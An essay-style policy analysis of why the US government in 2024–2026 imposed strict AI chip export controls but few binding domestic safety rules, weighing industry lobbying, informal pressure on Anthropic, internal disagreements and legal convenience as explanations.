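Domestic duties met organised opposition in the United States, whereas foreign companies affected by chip controls, such as a Malaysian cloud company, cannot vote in American elections. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order*, a copy of a January 2024 news report, describes technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists attacking the reporting duty days before its first major deadlines. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in March, the Republican Nancy Mace called it "quite frankly, illegal" and cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general.

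Nvidia's case is hard to explain this way. It is one of the most powerful companies in the country, and the chip controls reduce its sales. By May 2026, it and other American exporters had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, which would be worth about $100 billion at an illustrative price of $30,000 each. If politicians always avoided burdening American business, they would have controlled chips lightly and might have required the reports.

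The gap exists partly because the chip controls divided the industry, whereas trade groups for large parts of it had complained about the domestic reports. The controls hurt some American companies but helped AI developers by holding back their Chinese rivals. Nvidia could also sell much of its output elsewhere.

Foreign buyers sometimes have influence too, since the Trump administration gave diplomatic damage as one reason for dropping the Diffusion Rule. Political pressure seems to affect which controls survive and for how long, but it did not stop the government from imposing controls that were expensive for Nvidia.

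Industry opposition is also a weaker explanation for the lack of domestic rules in late 2026. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for binding federal duties, although some investors and other developers still opposed them. If the administration had held back only to avoid a fight with the leading developers, it had less reason to do so.

### Control without formal rules

On one view, having fewer rules at home does not necessarily mean less control. A government can control a domestic company without a licensing law by threatening its contracts, subpoenaing its records or calling its chief executive. It has much less power over a data centre in Jakarta, so it needs written rules about what may be sent there.

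Some events of 2026 support this. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using its models. Grantham-Philips reports in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that officials threatened to end Anthropic's contract, label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior.

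The Commerce Department's June directive may also have made OpenAI more willing to delay the general release of GPT-5.6, which the government approved in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration had in effect begun licensing models without explicit authority from Congress. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* goes further and suggests that officials wanted to block Americans from using Fable too, and used export law because it was available.

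If that is right, the gap between export controls and domestic oversight was smaller in summer 2026 than the written rules suggest. But this kind of pressure is not the same as safety oversight. In February the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not to test its models more carefully.

Informal control also creates uncertainty for other companies. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warns that companies may disclose fewer weaknesses if disclosure can lead to a recall. In a 1996 study cited by the Ninth Circuit, encryption vendors similarly said they had good reason to keep complaints about export licensing to themselves, because they depended on the regulators.

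### Disagreements inside the government

The administration may also have been divided. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, said the White House was studying a security review before release and compared it to drug approval. The order Trump signed the next month disclaimed any such requirement. Martijn Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, cites Hassett's remark as a sign that even the administration recognised a gap in its powers. Together with the order, the remark also suggests that people who wanted stronger rules had lost an argument.

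Lawyers at WilmerHale saw signs of a similar split over the November export rule.

Officials also described the June directive differently. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, presented it as a last resort after Anthropic had refused either to fix a dangerous jailbreak or to withdraw Fable. Anthropic disputed his account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Safety may have motivated some officials, while others were glad to see the company punished.

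Disagreements like these help explain why policy kept changing direction, as it did on the H20, but not why the side that wanted binding federal rules for developers kept losing. In June, Trump could have chosen binding or voluntary rules, and he signed the voluntary version.

### What these explanations leave over

Legal convenience explains why exports were easier to control than domestic training, but not why Trump revoked the reporting duty in January 2025. The duty already existed, and no court had struck it down. Some lawyers had doubts about it, and an essay in Lawfare argued that using this part of the Defense Production Act to govern frontier models conflicted with that part's intended marginal role. But the White House did not give this as its reason. A year later Hegseth threatened to use a much more coercive part of the same Act, which makes it hard to believe that Trump revoked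 the duty out of respect for the Act's limits.

Politics explains the revocation better, since Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's order. But making that promise was also a choice, and it did not rule out a yearly survey.

A lack of federal power explains the White House's opposition to state safety laws even less, because California and Utah could legislate without federal action. The White House also wasn't making room for strong federal rules, since it had proposed only light ones.

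The government's use of contracts supports the same conclusion. Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" of models, and the White House wanted federal buyers to insist on politically neutral ones. Officials could have required independent safety tests in the same contracts without a new law.

Commentators who stress the law still have a good point about emergencies. Rasser thinks that without a proper statute, officials will keep using "ill-fitting emergency tools". The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but thinks the administration's record of targeting its enemies leaves little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. Both explanations fit the June directive, so it doesn't show which is right.

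Bargaining is similarly ambiguous as evidence of motive. *Out of Control*, a law article, notes that the government agreed to limit an export rule covering affiliates of listed companies in return for economic concessions. This shows that officials were willing to bargain over the rule, but not that they had adopted it for money.

The most informative decisions are therefore those where officials had the power to go either way and had little to lose by supporting a safety measure. The revocation and the letter opposing Utah's bill come close to meeting both conditions. Even these decisions do not show that officials cared more about China than about a catastrophe, because an official who thought a catastrophe was very unlikely, or who disliked regulation of any kind, would have made the same two choices without thinking about China.
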